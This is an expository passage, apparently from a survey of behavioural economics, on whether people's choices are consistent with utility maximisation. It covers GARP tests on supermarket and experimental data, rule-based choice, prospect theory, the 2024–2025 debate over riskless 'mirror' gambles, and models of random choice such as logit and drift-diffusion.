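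One possible explanation is that gambling and buying food draw on different skills. To check, Chen and colleagues gave 302 other customers three tasks in one experiment: the gambling task, dividing money with a stranger, and spending 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes. People who were more consistent with gambles also tended to be more consistent with food when both tasks took place on the same kind of screen (a correlation of 0.31). The correlations for the other two pairs of tasks were 0.41 and 0.25.

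Customers' supermarket scores barely predicted their scores in other years or for other foods. Among 938 customers with four years of records, the correlation between scores in one pair of years and scores in the other pair was between 0.11 and 0.19. Scores for different pairs of food categories were about as weakly correlated. A measure this unstable can't correlate strongly with anything else, so noise probably explains part of the lack of correlation between supermarket scores and scores in the experiment.

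The two scores may also measure different skills. People who shopped more often had higher supermarket scores but not significantly higher experimental ones. People who did better on a short intelligence test made fewer plainly inferior choices in the experiment but were no more consistent in the supermarket. Chen and colleagues suggest that the experiment measures how well people solve a new problem, while the supermarket score measures how well they carry out a familiar routine. These results count against Choi and colleagues' claim of one general ability, but not against the link they found with wealth, because Chen and colleagues did not try to predict wealth.

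### Shuffling a person's choices

An index of 0.94 is impressive only if someone choosing at random would score lower. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) turned this comparison into a statistical test. The test assumes that a person chooses at random, and it classifies her as an approximate maximiser only if the evidence against that assumption is strong.

The test keeps a shopper's budget for each month but shuffles between months how she divided her spending. The rice and fish shopper spent 20% of her money on rice in March and 80% in April. Swapping these shares would give her 8 kilos of rice and 1 of fish in March, and 1 of rice and 8 of fish in April. These baskets don't contradict each other, so her real choices score worse than the shuffled ones. Many months can be shuffled into many orders, and Chen and colleagues used up to 10,000 per person. At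 the 5% level, a person passes if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions score as well as her real choices.

| Chen and colleagues' 1,055 shoppers | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no contradictions | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average index of simulated random choices | 0.635 | 0.847 |
| Approximate maximisers, 5% level | 77% | 23% |
| Approximate maximisers, 1% level | 68% | 5% |

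People who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket. The 23% who passed is well above the 5% or so expected by luck, but most shoppers' purchases were not clearly more consistent than shuffled versions of the same purchases. Those shoppers did not necessarily choose at random, because a person can also fail when her budgets provide too little information for the test. Three times as many shoppers had no contradictions as passed at the 1% level. Many of the shoppers without contradictions must have faced prices at which shuffled purchases had none either.

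### Why a high score can mislead

A shopper's choices can contradict each other only if her budgets cross, meaning that each budget allows some baskets the other doesn't. If she has $10 one month and $20 the next and prices stay the same, she could have bought the first month's basket in the second month but not the reverse, so she passes the consistency test whatever she buys. Supermarket prices change less than the exchange rates in an experiment, which is why random choices scored 0.847 in the supermarket and only 0.635 in the experiment.

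In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) encountered the same problem in two years of grocery records from 977 Denver households. To measure inconsistency, they found the set of revealed preferences with the lowest total dollar value that they could ignore to remove every contradiction, then divided that value by total spending. The rice and fish shopper scores 10%, because she spent $20 and ignoring one preference worth $2 is enough. The households averaged only 0.16%, but simulated households that chose at random from the same budgets also averaged only 0.45%. A typical household was more consistent than 73% of its random counterparts.

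Even this comparison depends on how researchers group the products. Dean and Martin had used three categories: drinks, meals and snacks. With 38 categories, the real households looked less consistent than the simulated random households, at 0.18% against 0.01%. The simulated households bought a little of everything, which almost never produces a contradiction, while real ones bought from about eight categories a month. When Dean and Martin made the simulated households divide their spending as real ones do, the real households were again the more consistent.

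Adding up purchases by month can also hide contradictions. Suppose the prices of rice and fish had switched in the middle of March and the shopper had made both purchases that month. The monthly record would show 6 kilos of each at an average price of $1.67, and the contradiction would not appear. When Dean and Martin used two-week periods instead of months, measured inconsistency rose from 0.16% to 0.48%, and almost no household was fully consistent. Part of the rise came from each household having 48 choices instead of 24, and so more opportunities to contradict itself.

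Their best evidence that individuals have stable goals came from pooling the purchases of 30 employed people under 40 who lived alone and treating them as one person's. Analysed separately, these people had an average inconsistency of 0.11% and were more consistent than random choosers. Their pooled purchases had an inconsistency of almost 12%, worse than the roughly 8% for a random group of the same size.

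### Rules that imitate maximisation

A person can also score well by following a simple rule. Halevy and Mayraz (2022), in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, asked 324 people to divide a budget among two, three or six imaginary companies. One company, picked at random, would pay them for each share they held. Participants tried deciding each problem separately and designing one rule for a whole set. They then chose one of these methods for ten more problems, and 67% chose to use a rule.

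Saving effort does not seem to explain the preference for rules. With six companies instead of two, the proportion of people whose separate decisions passed GARP fell from 78% to 50%, so the task was harder, yet rules were about equally popular in both cases. The preference did vary between groups. 79% of online workers chose a rule, compared with only 49% of participants from a university's subject pool. Halevy and Mayraz suspect that some of the university participants found the rule-making screen hard to use.

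Some decision rules produce choices that fit a utility function perfectly. A participant who buys equal numbers of shares in every company makes the same choices as someone who cares only about the worst outcome. But if the price differences grow, she may switch to buying only the cheapest shares, as if she did not care about risk. A researcher who had inferred from her earlier choices that she was extremely cautious would then predict the wrong purchase.

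Other rules fit no utility function. In one of Halevy and Mayraz's examples, an investor with a budget of 450 buys the same number of shares in every company whose share price is at most twice the lowest.

| Prices | Shares she buys | Cost of her other portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 12 and 14 | 25, 25 and 0 | 436 |
| 8, 9 and 16 | 13.6 of each | 425 |

Each portfolio costs less than 450 when she buys the other, so her choices violate GARP and no single goal fits them. But her efficiency index for the two choices is about 0.97, higher than the average in the Dutch and Chinese experiments.

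Halevy and Mayraz calculate that 72% of the people who chose to use a rule picked one with no simple utility function behind it. That figure includes the 17.5% who bought equal numbers of shares in every company. Those purchases fit a goal of making the worst outcome as good as possible, so a fairer figure is about 55%. Choosing a rule does not prove that a person lacks deeper preferences, because she may have picked the rule that came closest to them.

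According to Chen and colleagues, economists Geoffroy de Clippel, Ryan Oprea and Kareen Rozen similarly found in 2024 that people whose choices fit a utility function often rely on rules that mimic one. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in their own experiments, where about a quarter of participants regularly chose an option near the middle of the screen when the two prices were close. Of those who did so when gambling, 45% also did so when sharing money, compared with 20% of the others. Some of the correlation between tasks may therefore come from people using the same rule on similar screens.

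*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) treats passing GARP as perfect decision-making, while accepting that consumers do not maximise consciously. The experiments with rules make that equivalence doubtful. They also matter for judging people's explanations of their choices. An investor who says she always splits her money evenly may be exactly right, even though an economist can describe the same choices as maximising a utility function she has never thought about.

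### What a low score can hide

The rice and fish shopper looks less foolish if she still had several kilos of rice at home in March. That would explain why she bought little rice that month, when it was cheap, and restocked in April, when it was expensive. The record shows what she bought, not what she ate. Dean and Martin grouped purchases by month partly to reduce this problem, but doing so also hides real contradictions.

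Researchers can also get the prices wrong. In supermarket records, the price of "meat" can rise because a shopper has switched from chicken to beef. People misread prices too. *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* (Engle-Warnick and Mishagina, 2016) found a systematic relationship between prices and violations of consistency when people divided money with someone else. Some apparent contradictions may therefore be consistent responses to prices other than those recorded. Others may be slips of the hand or lapses of attention, which models of noisy choice try to measure.

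Household records combine several people's tastes, which could make a family look inconsistent even if each member is consistent. Dean and Martin expected to see this, but they found that households with a single head were less consistent than those with more than one.

Tastes can also change. GARP allows a person to want more food at some times than at others. If she buys 1 kilo each of rice and fish when both cost $1 a kilo, and 2 kilos each for a feast when both cost $2 a kilo, her choices satisfy GARP, although holding the feast in the cheaper month would have saved her $2. GARP doesn't allow a change in how she ranks the same baskets. Someone who prefers a bicycle to an umbrella on dry days and the umbrella on wet ones will look inconsistent to a researcher who has no record of the weather.

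Changes in taste, like the effort of thinking, explain too much if researchers can assume them after the fact. Chen and colleagues tested a change they could date, the change of season. They measured how far a shopper's index fell when they combined two seasons, and compared this with the fall when they split the same months at random instead. For spring and winter, the average fall was 0.012 with the seasonal split and 0.010 with the random one. Shoppers did lean towards vegetables in spring, and the difference of 0.002 was larger than chance would explain, but it accounts for very little of their inconsistency.

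## Are departures from the model mistakes, preferences or confusion?

Psychologists have found departures from the maximising model that most people make in the same direction, whereas random slips should push choices in every direction. People may be making mistakes that they would correct if they noticed them. They may have preferences that the model leaves out. Or they may have misunderstood the experimenter's question, in which case we can learn little from their answers about how they choose elsewhere.

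### Framing, preference reversal and prospect theory

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes, but described by deaths. They could let 400 people die for certain or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% chose the certain option. Psychologists call this a framing effect, because changing the description of the outcomes changes the choice.

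A utility function scores outcomes, so it must give a programme the same score under either description. DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that the framing effect remains when the descriptions state what happens to all 600 people. This is evidence that the effect does not arise only because people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" when the other 400 are unmentioned.

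Preference reversals occur when people rank two gambles differently depending on whether they choose between them or put a price on each. One bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. Another offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but demand a higher price for the riskier one.

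Suppose a woman chooses the safer of two bets but would sell it for $4 and the riskier one for $6. Her prices rank the bets in the opposite order from her choice, so no utility function fits both. One explanation is that people naming a price start from the top prize of $16 and do not come down far enough. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979) set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it with real money.

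Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) changed expected utility in two ways. It scores gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, instead of scoring final wealth. It also replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), so that a chance p of winning x scores

w(p) × v(x)

Small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The result is the "fourfold pattern".

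| Gamble | Average result | Typical valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | gain of $2.50 | worth more than $2.50 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | gain of $22.50 | worth less than $22.50 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | loss of $2.50 | worth paying more than $2.50 to avoid |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | loss of $22.50 | worth paying less than $22.50 to avoid |

People therefore seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. The theory also includes loss aversion, meaning that losses count for more than gains of the same size. If a man gives losses 1.8 times the weight of gains, he will refuse a coin toss that could cost him $10 unless he could win at least $18.

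### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, suggested that people may have no settled valuation to begin with. They asked business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered $8.64 on average for a cordless trackball and $16.09 for a cordless keyboard. Those in the highest fifth offered $26.18 and $55.64. Both groups valued the keyboard at about twice as much as the trackball, but an irrelevant number seemed to have set the overall level of their offers. If so, a person's choices could satisfy GARP even though she had no fixed preference before the experiment.

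Later experiments have mostly found much weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for gambles. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) found no effect when they offered people a random price for a bottle of wine. They suggest that a random price has less influence when people can easily see that it is uninformative. It now looks doubtful that an obviously random number can triple what people will pay.

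### How doubt imitates probability weighting

Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023) offers another explanation for some of these patterns. Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about which decision is best for her, given her own preferences. The researchers measure it by asking people how certain they are, as a percentage, that they made their best decision. Enke and Graeber (2026) admit in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* that they cannot say exactly what a 75% chance of $80 is worth to them.

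Someone in doubt may start from a middling answer and move only part of the way towards her own estimate. If k is how far she trusts that estimate,

answer = k × estimate + (1 − k) × middle value

Suppose she has no taste or distaste for risk, k is 0.7, and the middle value for a $25 prize is $12.50.

| Chance of winning $25 | Average payoff | Her answer | Probability that seems to lie behind it |
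|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.50 | $5.50 | 22% |
| 50% | $12.50 | $12.50 | 50% |
| 90% | $22.50 | $19.50 | 78% |

An economist who saw only her answers would conclude that she gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. She would also pay $5.50 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25 and $19.50 to avoid a 90% chance, which completes the fourfold pattern. If she trusted her estimates less, with k at 0.5, her answers for the two extreme gains would be $7.50 and $17.50.

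Asking someone for a probability instead of a price tests whether she overweights small probabilities or is unsure of her answer. Suppose she is asked what chance of winning $25 would be as good as $2.50 for certain. If she overweights small probabilities, she should name a chance below 10%. If she is unsure, she will shade her answer towards 50% and say, for example, 22%, as if she underweighted small probabilities. Enke and Graeber report that probability weighting reverses when experimenters ask for probabilities, and that both the usual pattern and the reversed one are linked to cognitive uncertainty.

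Carelessness can produce the same averages. If 70% of people correctly value the 10% chance of $25 at $2.50 and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25, the average answer is again $5.50. But the median, the middle answer when all are put in order, stays at $2.50. The choice between averages and medians mattered in a dispute that began in 2024.

### Gambles with the risk removed

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the fourfold pattern and loss aversion depend on risk. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one gamble, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the ordinary version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the riskless "mirror", it paid the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which was $22.50 for certain. Participants valued both versions by choosing between the boxes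 and a series of rising sums of money.

Anyone who values this mirror at less than $22.50 is giving up money. Yet the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. Loss aversion was 80% as strong, although anyone who avoided plainly bad choices had no real chance of losing money on the mirrors. For example, if half the boxes cost $10 and half pay $14, the mirror pays $2 for certain, so turning it down cannot avoid a loss.

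People who showed the patterns strongly in the mirrors also tended to show them strongly in the gambles, with a correlation of 0.62. Attitudes to risk alone would produce the patterns in the gambles but not in the mirrors, and only 14% of participants fit that description. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes, which people make because valuing either kind of object is hard.

### Were the participants confused?

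Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied in 2025 that many participants had not understood the mirrors. Before the valuations, participants answered questions about how each version paid out, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly but valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added a check that does not depend on the quiz. A 90% chance of $25 is better than a 10% chance of $25, whatever a person's attitude to risk. In Oprea's data, 21% of participants gave valuations that broke this kind of rule, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale, so they create a false fourfold pattern. Carelessness can also explain the correlation of 0.62, because people who are careless with gambles are probably careless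 with mirrors too.

Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that his result disappears only if one both drops three quarters of the participants and switches from averages to medians. Among participants with no quiz errors, average valuations of mirrors still followed the fourfold pattern, and valuations of mirrors and gambles were still strongly correlated. About three quarters of these participants' valuation errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

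That last figure does not rule out careless answers. Someone who picks at random between $0 and $25 will overvalue a 10% chance nine times out of ten, because most of the scale lies above the right answer.

Oprea also defended the quiz as training. Participants had to correct each error before going on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 10% repeatedly answered as if the mirrors were gambles. People who made more quiz errors also showed stronger patterns in the gambles, and he argued that mistaking mirrors for gambles could not explain this. He took quiz errors mainly as a sign of low effort, which he counts as part of a response to complexity.

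By this point the two sides agreed that careless or effort-saving answers can look like probability weighting, but they still disagreed about whether these answers explain the earlier experiments. The difference between 21% and 3% suggests that Oprea's participants were a poor guide to people in simpler studies. Careless answers also cannot explain the disease problem, because people choosing at random would split evenly under both descriptions.

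### Wakker's objection

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted that riskless objects can produce the same patterns but denied that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never thought the patterns were rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not think the patterns were confined to risk. They based the theory on general features of perception, such as people's greater sensitivity to changes in temperature or brightness than to absolute levels. Finding the patterns without risk therefore supports their account.

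Part of the disagreement comes from the word "preference". Economists usually mean whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, sensible or not, while Oprea means only the ranking that matters for the person's welfare. If a man overpays for a lottery ticket because the gamble is hard to value, he has revealed a preference for it in the usual sense, but in Oprea's sense he has made a mistake. Prospect theory can predict the purchase whether it is called a preference or a mistake, so Oprea's experiment bears more on what the man wants than on what he will do.

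### Later experiments with mirrors

Experiments with simpler choices have given conflicting results. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people choosing between two options treated mirrors and gambles almost identically. Wu ran his own experiment of this kind and found large differences. According to Data Colada, his participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with real gambles, but not with mirrors.

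Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest later test in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, giving 1,200 people displays like Oprea's but with bags of tickets instead of boxes. In the main comparison, people chose between a sure amount and a bag. The sure amount was $1 above the bag's average value in half the problems and $1 below in the other half, so someone who went by the averages would take the sure amount 50% of the time.

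| How often people took the sure amount | Real gambles | Riskless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 78% | 60% |
| Added reminders that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| People with no errors in the quiz | 81% | 49% |
| People with at least one error | 75% | 58% |

People who understood the riskless version showed no bias towards the sure amount, yet they were very cautious with real gambles. People who made quiz errors were slightly less cautious with real gambles. Oprea had found the opposite, and this result does not fit his view that such errors identify people who take the same shortcuts everywhere. However, only a quarter of participants made no errors, and the experiment tested caution over small sums, not the full fourfold pattern.

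These results make confusion a good explanation for much of the resemblance between mirrors and gambles. They do not prove that caution with real gambles is a genuine preference, because a person can understand exactly how a gamble pays out and still struggle to decide what it is worth to her.

### Letting people correct themselves

One way to identify a mistake is to show people their choices and ask whether they stand by them. Savage did this with his own choices when he found that they broke his axioms. He reversed one choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

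Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied this question experimentally in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked people which rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow. Anyone who endorsed a rule agreed that it would determine some of their paid choices. People endorsed the standard rules about 85% of the time and deliberately absurd opposites only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing with everything.

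The participants then chose between gambles, and those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that people changed to fit the rule as mistakes by the participants' own standards. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) similarly treats the choices people make after reconsidering as a better guide to their attitudes to risk.

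The results behind the combined figure differ greatly between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found good evidence that people were more likely to revise their choices than they were for the absurd rules for only two of the six rules. The first was transitivity, and the second was that someone who picks an option should still pick it when other options are removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, although the effects were smaller.

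One of the other four rules is independence, which expected utility depends on. Suppose a man prefers $23 for certain to an 80% chance of $30. If he maximises expected utility and the utility of winning nothing is zero, then

u(23) > 0.8 × u(30)

Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers a certain $23 to an 80% chance of $30 should also prefer a 20% chance of $23 to a 16% chance of $30, because both probabilities have been multiplied by 0.2. Many people switch to the $30 gamble, which economists call the common ratio effect. According to Bayle and colleagues, other experiments have found that people keep violating independence even after hearing Savage's arguments for it.

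The switch may therefore reflect a real preference, such as a special liking for certainty. But Bayle and colleagues suspect that people may fail to see the conflict, because mixtures of gambles are hard to compare. A revision is also hard to interpret, since people may be giving in to the researcher. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both this method and the use of explicit arguments as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching".

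### Three tests that disagree

Governments that use nudges to improve people's choices need to know which choices to correct. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could calculate perfectly would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a quick rule can be worth using when thinking takes effort, even if it sometimes leads to a worse option.

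An experiment with 999 people compared three ways of finding improvable choices, applying each to people's habit of taking a sure amount over a gamble with a similar average payoff. The first is to check whether people can describe the options correctly. The second is to ask how confident they are in their choice. The third, Oprea's approach, is to look for the same pattern in a riskless task, where it must be an error.

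| Test | Result | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People took the sure amount 75% of the time when they described the options correctly and 67% when they did not | Caution does not come from misunderstanding |
| Confidence | People took the sure amount 78% of the time when fairly confident and 43% when not | Taking the gamble is the suspect choice |
| Riskless comparison | People took the sure amount 76% of the time with real gambles and 64% in riskless versions | Caution is the suspect choice |

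The test of understanding has the best record, but it failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices in riskless problems, where one option was plainly worth more. Some people also mistook riskless options for risky ones, as they did with Oprea's mirrors. When people described a riskless option as risky, they took the sure amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they did not.

Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they had been less than certain about their choices. For half of the risky choices, the top-rated reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. The researchers concluded that low confidence often reflects the riskiness of the chosen option rather than doubt about having chosen well.

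Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question to clarify this answer. Of those who gave it as their top reason, 74% said that not knowing how much money they would get made them unsure which option they preferred. So most had understood the question about confidence, and the risk had made it harder to choose. Bernheim's participants gave their reasons long after choosing, so Enke and Graeber also suspect that some made them up. Enke and Graeber's follow-up question also came after the choice, so some of the same doubt applies to its answers.

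Enke and Graeber now say that cognitive uncertainty is not a reliable test for mistakes, and that their earlier work was sometimes unclear about this. They prefer to attribute many anomalies to people's imperfect information about themselves. If a woman knows how much risk she is willing to take but can't work out which gamble suits her, an adviser who is better at arithmetic could improve her choice. Suppose another woman doesn't know how much risk she is willing to take, so she moves her answer towards the middle and values a 10% chance of $25 at $5.50. An adviser with the same information could do no better. Her answer is a reasonable response to her doubt, but she might give a different one if she knew her own tastes.

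## How much of choice is random?

A woman who is unsure of her own tastes may value a gamble at $5.50 today and $7 tomorrow. Basic utility theory can't account for this variation, because it predicts that someone who prefers one option to another will choose it every time. Psychologists have long known that people are less consistent than that. In 1927 Louis Leon Thurstone pointed out that a person who compares the same two lights several times will sometimes call one brighter and sometimes the other.

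### Asking the same question again

Mosteller and Nogee brought Thurstone's idea into economics in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). They repeatedly offered ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen small bets that would either lose them 5 cents or win them a prize. People accepted the same bet on some occasions and refused it on others, especially when the two options were about equally attractive.

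The experimenters used this variation to measure utility. They treated a man as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. As Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, they set the utility of refusing at 0 and of losing 5 cents at −1. Suppose a man has a one-in-three chance of winning and accepts half the time when the prize is 12 cents. Winning 12 cents must then have a utility of 2 for him, because a one-third chance of gaining 2 balances a two-thirds chance of losing 1.

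Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had eight Harvard students choose between the gambles in ten similar pairs, 20 times per pair over five weeks. In 78 of the 80 combinations of student and pair, the student did not always choose the same gamble. Many later experiments, including one by Hey and Orme (1994), found the same kind of switching.

How often people change their choice when asked the same question again depends heavily on the question. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 students in Los Angeles ten questions three times each, with other questions in between and without telling them that questions would repeat. One question offered a choice between a gamble paying 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens and another paying 19, 32, 38 or 86, with each amount equally likely. Both gambles average 43.75 tokens, and 51% of students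 switched at least once. Only 3% switched when the choice was between a gamble paying 23 or 30 tokens and one that usually paid 5 and never more than 31.

Although 90% of the students switched on at least one question, they gave the same answer all three times in more than 78% of cases. The 78% figure comes from *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025), which also reports a new experiment with 103 students in Zurich. These students answered seven of the original questions and 30 new ones, four times each. They switched in 50% of cases on the hard questions, 1.5% on the easy ones and 16% on the new ones, most of which were of intermediate difficulty.

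Agranov and Ortoleva argued that closeness in expected utility could not explain why people switched on hard questions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the average payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and at least 15 in the easy ones, so the effects of difficulty and closeness could not be separated in the original data. Across all the questions, including the intermediate ones, people switched more as the expected utilities got closer.

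Calling these choices random can mean that mental noise disturbs the comparison, that the person mixes her answers on purpose, or that an unrecorded factor, such as hunger, decided each choice. These possibilities have different implications for whether she is pursuing a stable goal.

### Noise around a fixed goal

Random utility models add noise to each option's score. A person chooses x over y when

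u(x) + noise in x > u(y) + noise in y

Under one common assumption about the noise, this gives the logit formula, which *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) writes with a noise parameter λ:

P(x over y) = exp(u(x)/λ) / [exp(u(x)/λ) + exp(u(y)/λ)]

She almost always takes the better option when λ is close to zero, and is about equally likely to take either when λ is very large. The size of the gap between scores matters as well as their order, because noise can more easily overturn a small gap. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to infer a person's goals from how often she chooses each option.

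Suppose a woman's utilities for an apple, a pear and a plum are 2, 1 and 0, and λ is 1. She chooses the apple over the pear 73% of the time, the pear over the plum 73% of the time, and the apple over the plum 88% of the time. If she makes each choice once, her choices can form a cycle in two ways:

- apple over pear, pear over plum, plum over apple: 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12 ≈ 6.4%
- pear over apple, plum over pear, apple over plum: 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88 ≈ 6.4%

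About 13% of such sets of three choices form a cycle, even though her goal never changes. A researcher who saw only one of these cycles would conclude that no utility function fits her choices. The shuffling test on supermarket purchases does not solve this problem, because it compares shoppers with people choosing at random rather than with noisy maximisers.

The calculation assumes that the noise in each answer is independent. Someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it will seem more consistent than they are. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) therefore allows for anything from independent answers to perfect repetition.

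Under logit, cycles are equally likely in both directions, but in Tversky's data they are not. His gambles ran from a (a 7 in 24 chance of $5) to e (an 11 in 24 chance of $4). Each step raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. He showed the chances as unnumbered sectors of a disc and expected people to ignore small differences between them.

One of the eight students in Tversky's experiment chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but then chose e over a 85% of the time. If his choices were independent, he would make all five of these choices, which form a cycle, about 37% of the time and all five opposite choices less than 0.1% of the time. Noise around fixed utilities would not favour one direction so strongly. Tversky had selected the eight students from 18 because they had shown this pattern in a trial session, so we cannot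 infer from his results how common it is.

Another student said he went by the prize when the chances were similar and by the chances when they were far apart. Tversky found that this rule described the student's choices well. Yet when Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. A person can report his rule correctly without realising that it can lead to intransitive choices.

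Another possible explanation is that the student with the 37% figure may have had a consistent ranking at every moment, but not always the same one. A ranking can contain at most four of the cycle's five links, because all five together would place a above itself. The five proportions therefore cannot add up to more than 4 in the long run. His add up to 4.1, but with only 20 showings per pair, the excess could be due to luck. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. *Predictably intransitive preferences* reports evidence to the contrary, from gambles for which a cycle can be the most common pattern even after allowing for noisy but transitive choice.

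### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Logit describes how often people switch but not what happens in their minds while they decide. Sequential sampling models fill this gap. In the best known, the drift-diffusion model, a person keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at zero. At each moment she gets a noisy impression of which option is better and adds it to the total:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α[u(x) − u(y)] + noise

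She chooses x if the total rises to a threshold b and y if it falls to −b. The number α measures how strongly the difference in utility affects each impression.

When the steps are very small, this model produces the same choice probabilities as logit, but it also predicts how long she takes to choose. The table uses the fruit example and assumes she needs 10 seconds on average to choose between two equally good options.

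| Gap in utility | Threshold | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | normal | neither is better | 10 seconds |
| 1 | normal | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 2 | normal | 88% | 7.6 seconds |
| 1 | doubled | 88% | 30 seconds |

In the last two rows she is equally consistent, once because the choice is easy and once because she is careful. These cases look the same in a logit model, but response times can be used to distinguish them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, used this approach to study why people choose less consistently between two slot machines when they have more turns left. They attributed most of the change to a lower ratio of signal to noise in people's impressions of the rewards, and little of it to a lower threshold. Either a weaker signal or more noise could lower the ratio.

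The response times of Agranov and Ortoleva's students fit the model's main prediction. The first time they saw a question, the students took a median of 10 seconds if it was hard and 4 seconds if it was easy.

Some of the noise seems to enter when people work out what each option is worth. Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, asked 33 people to rate foods twice and then choose between them. People chose less consistently when their two ratings of the same food differed more, even after controlling for the gap between the foods' average ratings. This variation in ratings had no reliable effect on how confident they felt, so confidence may be a poor guide to this kind of noise.

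### Switching on purpose

In another part of their experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked students seven of the questions three times in a row, and told them beforehand. Of these students, 71% still switched answers at least once, and between 33% and 48% switched on each hard question. The students' median time on the hard questions fell from 7 seconds for the first answer to 2 seconds for the repeats, about as long as it took to move the mouse.

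Students were paid for only one randomly chosen round, so a student who picked one gamble twice and the other once had a two-thirds chance of getting the first and a one-third chance of getting the second. Someone who maximises expected utility gains nothing from mixing like this, because the mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of the two gambles' expected utilities and can't be higher than that of the better gamble.

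A cautious person might gain from choosing at random, however. Suppose she has two ways of valuing gambles and always goes by the lower value. Gamble x is worth $10 to her by the first method and $2 by the second, while gamble z is worth $2 by the first and $10 by the second. She values either gamble alone at $2, but a coin flip between them is worth roughly $6 by both methods.

Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who had changed their answer when the same question was repeated in a row. Of these, 41 said they had switched deliberately, most often to spread their risk. In the first part of the experiment, 29% of students had also paid a token worth 5 cents at least once to let a coin decide. Higher stakes made little difference. When Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the prizes by ten in a separate experiment, 13 of 26 students switched.

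They concluded that deliberate mixing was the main cause of switching. This assumes, as they acknowledge, that noise stays the same from one repeat to the next. If the mind forms a fresh impression each time, a person with a fixed goal can also switch between consecutive repeats. The faster answers could come from familiarity with the question. Telling people that a question will appear three times may also lead them to think they should vary their answers.

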